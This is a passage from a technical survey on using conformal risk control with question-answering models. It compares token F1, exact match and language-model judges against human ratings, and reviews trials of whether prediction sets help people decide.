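|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Share of answers where measure and people agree | 55% | 76% | 90% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Rank correlation across 12 systems | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Ho and colleagues | Correlation across answers | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | Share of items where measure and people agree | not given | 89% | 93% |

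Two of these rows understate how well the older measures do on ordinary answers. Bulian and colleagues left out every answer that matched a reference exactly, so exact match rejects all their pairs, and its 55% is the share of pairs that people also rejected. Ho and colleagues' sample also seems to contain few exact matches. None of Llama 3.1 70B's 161 answers in it matched exactly, although the model's answers matched 61% of the time on one of the four source collections and 34% on another.

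How well F1 agrees with human judgments also depends on the cut-off. In Ho and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.45 with a cut-off of 0.3 but only 0.24 with a cut-off of 0.7, barely better than exact match. A developer who turns the F1 loss into a yes-or-no test at 0.7 therefore gets much less agreement with people than at 0.3.

The result for lists is the most favourable to word overlap, probably because the items are mostly short names, dates and titles. But the 89% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.74 for word overlap and 0.79 for the judge. Together, the agreement and kappa figures imply that people accepted only about a quarter of the items, so a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 75% of the time. They also imply that word overlap's errors were mostly wrong items it accepted, which is the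 more dangerous kind of error for a guarantee.

F1 also depends on how a model phrases its answers. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people accepted the same share of answers, 71.4%, from R2-D2, a system built for short answers, and from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model that tended to write long statements. Yet average F1 was 61.4 for R2-D2 and 27.5 for InstructGPT. When the prompt included 64 example answers, InstructGPT's F1 rose to 50.5, while the share of its answers that people accepted rose only to 75.8%.

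*CUS-QA* (2025) gives the strongest evidence for overlap measures. On text questions whose answers are mostly names, these measures ranked systems much as people did, with correlations above 0.85, though they agreed less with people on individual answers. Ranking systems well isn't enough for calibration, because the calibration rule compares the average loss with α. A measure that put every system's accuracy 20 points too low would rank the systems perfectly but still give the wrong threshold.

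The error in measured accuracy depends on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared lexical matching with human judgement for five systems. Matching understated accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points on Natural Questions, but by at most 5 on TriviaQA. The experiments that sampled answers to TriviaQA questions and checked them by exact match are therefore more reliable than the F1 experiment on Natural Questions.

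### A negated answer and a long one

A wrong answer can have a high token F1. One question in the data of Bulian and colleagues asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". If a model answers "NP is equal to co-NP", which means the opposite, all five of its tokens are in the reference, so precision is 1. It has five of the reference's six tokens, so recall is 5/6 and F1 is 10/11, or about 0.91. A real system's wrong answer, "P is not equal to NP", also scores above 0.8.

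Another question asks why Warsaw has so many plant species, and the reference is the single word "location". A system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", which Bulian and colleagues consider better than the reference because it adds relevant detail. Only one of its 13 words is in the reference, so precision is 1/13, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.14. (Ignoring "the" raises it to 0.17.)

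Under the best-answer F1 loss, a set with only the negated answer looks almost perfect, with a loss of 0.09. A set with only the good answer about Warsaw looks like a near-total failure, with a loss of 0.86, which pushes the calibration rule towards a larger λ.

Token F1 values between 0 and 1 are less informative about correctness than they seem. Among the answers that Bulian and colleagues collected, the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable ones was similar at every level of F1 above zero. An average F1 of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the answers are 70% right.

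### Missing references make the sets larger

Calibration counts a right answer as wrong if it isn't among the references. Suppose that at some λ, 8% of the sets contain no right answer, and another 7% contain a right answer but none that an annotator wrote down. The measured risk is then 15%. With α = 0.1, the rule rejects this λ although the true risk of 8% is acceptable, and it keeps enlarging the sets until the measured risk is low enough.

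The guarantee still holds because the measured loss is never lower than the true loss, but missing references make the sets larger. If more than 10% of questions have no candidate that matches a reference, no threshold passes, even if every candidate for those questions is correct.

The problem affects the Natural Questions experiment, whose answers came from Dense Passage Retrieval, one of the 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested. People accepted 58.8% of that system's first answers, but only 45.9% passed exact match. F1 gives partial credit to some of the answers that people accepted and exact match did not. Even so, some of the 25 answers in an average set were probably included only because an earlier correct answer scored too low.

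Bulian and colleagues measured how the test of correctness used in calibration affects the size of prediction sets. They built the sets from a reading model's ranked answers, at most 20 per question, and changed only that test. They trained BEM, a small model, on the human ratings to predict whether an answer is acceptable.

| Target coverage | Set size: exact match with references | Set size: F1 | Set size: BEM | Set size: references plus answers people accepted |
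|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18.2 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 11.3 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

All four versions met their targets. At the 90% target, better labels cut the average set from 11.3 answers to 4.3 with the same model and ranking. These questions already had about three references each, so better labels may help more in collections with only one. For the most accurate model in the study, average F1 was 95.0 with all the references and 87.3 with just one. At α = 0.1, a system that returned only that model's first answer would meet the target with all the references but miss it with one.

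### When a model is the judge

Many developers now use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. The best judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items with three human labels each, and 27 reached that level. The average kappa between two people was 0.80.

A judge can agree well with people on average but poorly on some types of answer. The best judge in Ho and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.90 with people on numbers but only 0.35 on job titles, where it was too lenient. For example, one question asked which profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". The judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human rater rejected. The 0.35 figure is uncertain because only 72 answers were about jobs.

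Earlier automatic judges sometimes accepted long answers that contained invented details. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people rejected 86 of InstructGPT's answers. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30 of those, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. The judge that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used in 2026 was slightly stricter than people overall, and a model's average score moved by less than 0.002 over five runs. Repeated runs reveal only random noise, so they would not expose a consistent error, such as a judge always being lenient about job titles.

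Calibrating with a judge gives a guarantee about the judge's verdicts. If it wrongly rejects answers, the effect is the same as with missing references, and the sets grow. If it wrongly accepts answers, the true risk can exceed the target. For a yes-or-no loss,

true risk ≤ α + e,

where e is the share of new questions whose set contains an answer the judge wrongly accepts and no right answer.

This e can be much larger than the judge's error rate on single answers, because the judge can make a mistake on every wrong answer in a set. Suppose the judge accepts 3% of wrong answers and its errors are independent. It then accepts at least one answer from a set of five wrong ones 14% of the time, and from a set of 25 wrong ones 53% of the time. In practice, wrong answers to one question often resemble each other, so the errors would be correlated and e would grow more slowly. But lowering α enlarges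 the sets, so it can still raise e.

### What a better loss costs

The theorem still holds, because it accepts any bounded loss that never rises as the set grows. A developer can replace F1 with any score between 0 and 1 for a single answer, such as a human rating, and define the loss as one minus the highest score in the set. As with F1, adding answers can't lower the highest score, so the loss never rises and the proof applies unchanged.

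Using human ratings instead of F1 takes more labelling. Once annotators have written reference answers, F1 can score any model's answers against them. Human ratings apply only to the answers that were rated, so a new model needs new ratings. Rating 25 candidates for each of 500 calibration questions takes 12,500 judgements. Annotators can make far fewer if they check candidates in the order they enter the set and stop at the first correct one, but this works only with yes-or-no ratings.

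It is cheaper to let a model judge everything and have people estimate its errors. Bulian and colleagues corrected for false acceptances before they calibrated with F1 or BEM. In a simple version, people check every candidate that the judge accepted on 300 separate questions. Suppose the judge accepted at least one wrong candidate on six of them. With 95% confidence, the true share of such questions is at most about 4%, and e can't exceed that share at any λ. To keep the true risk at 0.1, the developer therefore calibrates at 0.06. If the judge made this mistake on 10% of questions, the developer couldn't meet the target this way.

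Raters also disagree with each other. Two raters gave the same verdict 92% of the time in the data of Bulian and colleagues and 86% of the time in that of Kamalloo and colleagues, whose annotators differed mostly on ambiguous, list-style and time-dependent questions. Both disagreement rates, 8% and 14%, exceed a risk level of 0.05, so at that level the guarantee depends heavily on whose judgement defines a right answer.

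### Do people decide better with sets?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs that they saw for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or chose the type of a name in a Wikipedia sentence. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three labels, and one saw a conformal prediction set. Participants knew the coverage, which was about the same for both kinds of set, but did not see the model's ranking or probabilities.

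| Task | Labels to choose from | Model's first choice right | Conformal set contains the right label | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three labels on all three tasks, and more accurate than people without help. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets are smaller on average, and their size indicates the model's uncertainty, but the trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages. It found no consistent effect on speed.

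In a follow-up with 50 new participants, a less efficient procedure raised the average size of the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77, and participants' accuracy fell to 56.9%. Fewer of these sets had only one label, and people did best with single-label sets.

On both text tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people who were given its prediction sets. For emotions, it was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than they were. The right label was in 91.8% of the sets, so on about a third of the comments people saw it and chose another. The text models may have done better partly because they were trained on labels from the same collections, which helped them predict the annotators' choices. The image model had no such training on its collection, and people did better than it did. Hiding the ranking probably also lowered people's accuracy, since users who saw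 it could have chosen the model's first label.

These two tasks provide evidence about text, but with ten fixed labels. Participants did not have to compare model-written sentences or use a set in which five answers were partly right.

### Where sets did not help

The clearest negative results come only from image classification. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Overall accuracy was 41% when participants saw no prediction, 63% with the model's first choice, 64% with its top ten and 66% with a conformal set, so most of the benefit came from seeing any prediction.

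On easy photographs, sets did no better than the simpler displays, or did worse. On hard photographs from the model's usual source, people using sets were 74% accurate when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% accurate when the sets averaged about 51. The photographs with larger sets were also harder, so size alone may not explain the drop. When people using sets answered wrongly on photographs from this source, the set contained the right label 60% of the time.

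Zhang and colleagues also blurred photographs or added snow and frost to see what happens when inputs differ from the calibration data. They measured accuracy on the hard photographs.

| Average set size | No prediction | First choice | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets of 30 labels helped a great deal, but sets of 91 did not help. The other displays could do harm, because people trusted predictions that were mostly wrong. The sets avoided this harm partly because they still contained the right label for 90% of the chosen photographs, though no theorem guarantees this after such a shift.

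One response to people's mistakes is to let them choose only from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), another large image study, found that people did better under this rule than when they could pick any label. But the rule guarantees an error whenever the set lacks the right label, even for people who would have been right on their own. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use conformal risk control to limit how often the sets cause such people to err. If a shorter list never makes the right label harder to choose, this harm occurs only when the set omits that label, so it becomes rarer as the sets grow. They found that limiting the harm lowers average accuracy somewhat.

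Users who may choose freely have to decide how to interpret a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is not fully defined. For example, users can't tell from a set with 90% coverage that contains "Paris" and "Lyon" whether the two answers are equally likely or one is nearly certain.

Set size, the obvious clue to how much to trust a set, can mislead users. In the earlier example of medical exam questions, the smallest sets missed most often, so a user who trusted them most would have been relying on the least reliable sets. Xin and colleagues also found that rewording a question can change the size of its set.

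*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) studies a setting closer to sets of generated text. Nineteen people at a university answered a question after seeing one answer from GPT-4, then answered the same question again after seeing ten. The ten answers were sampled without a calibrated threshold, and each person worked on only one question, so the study can't test whether a coverage guarantee improves decisions.
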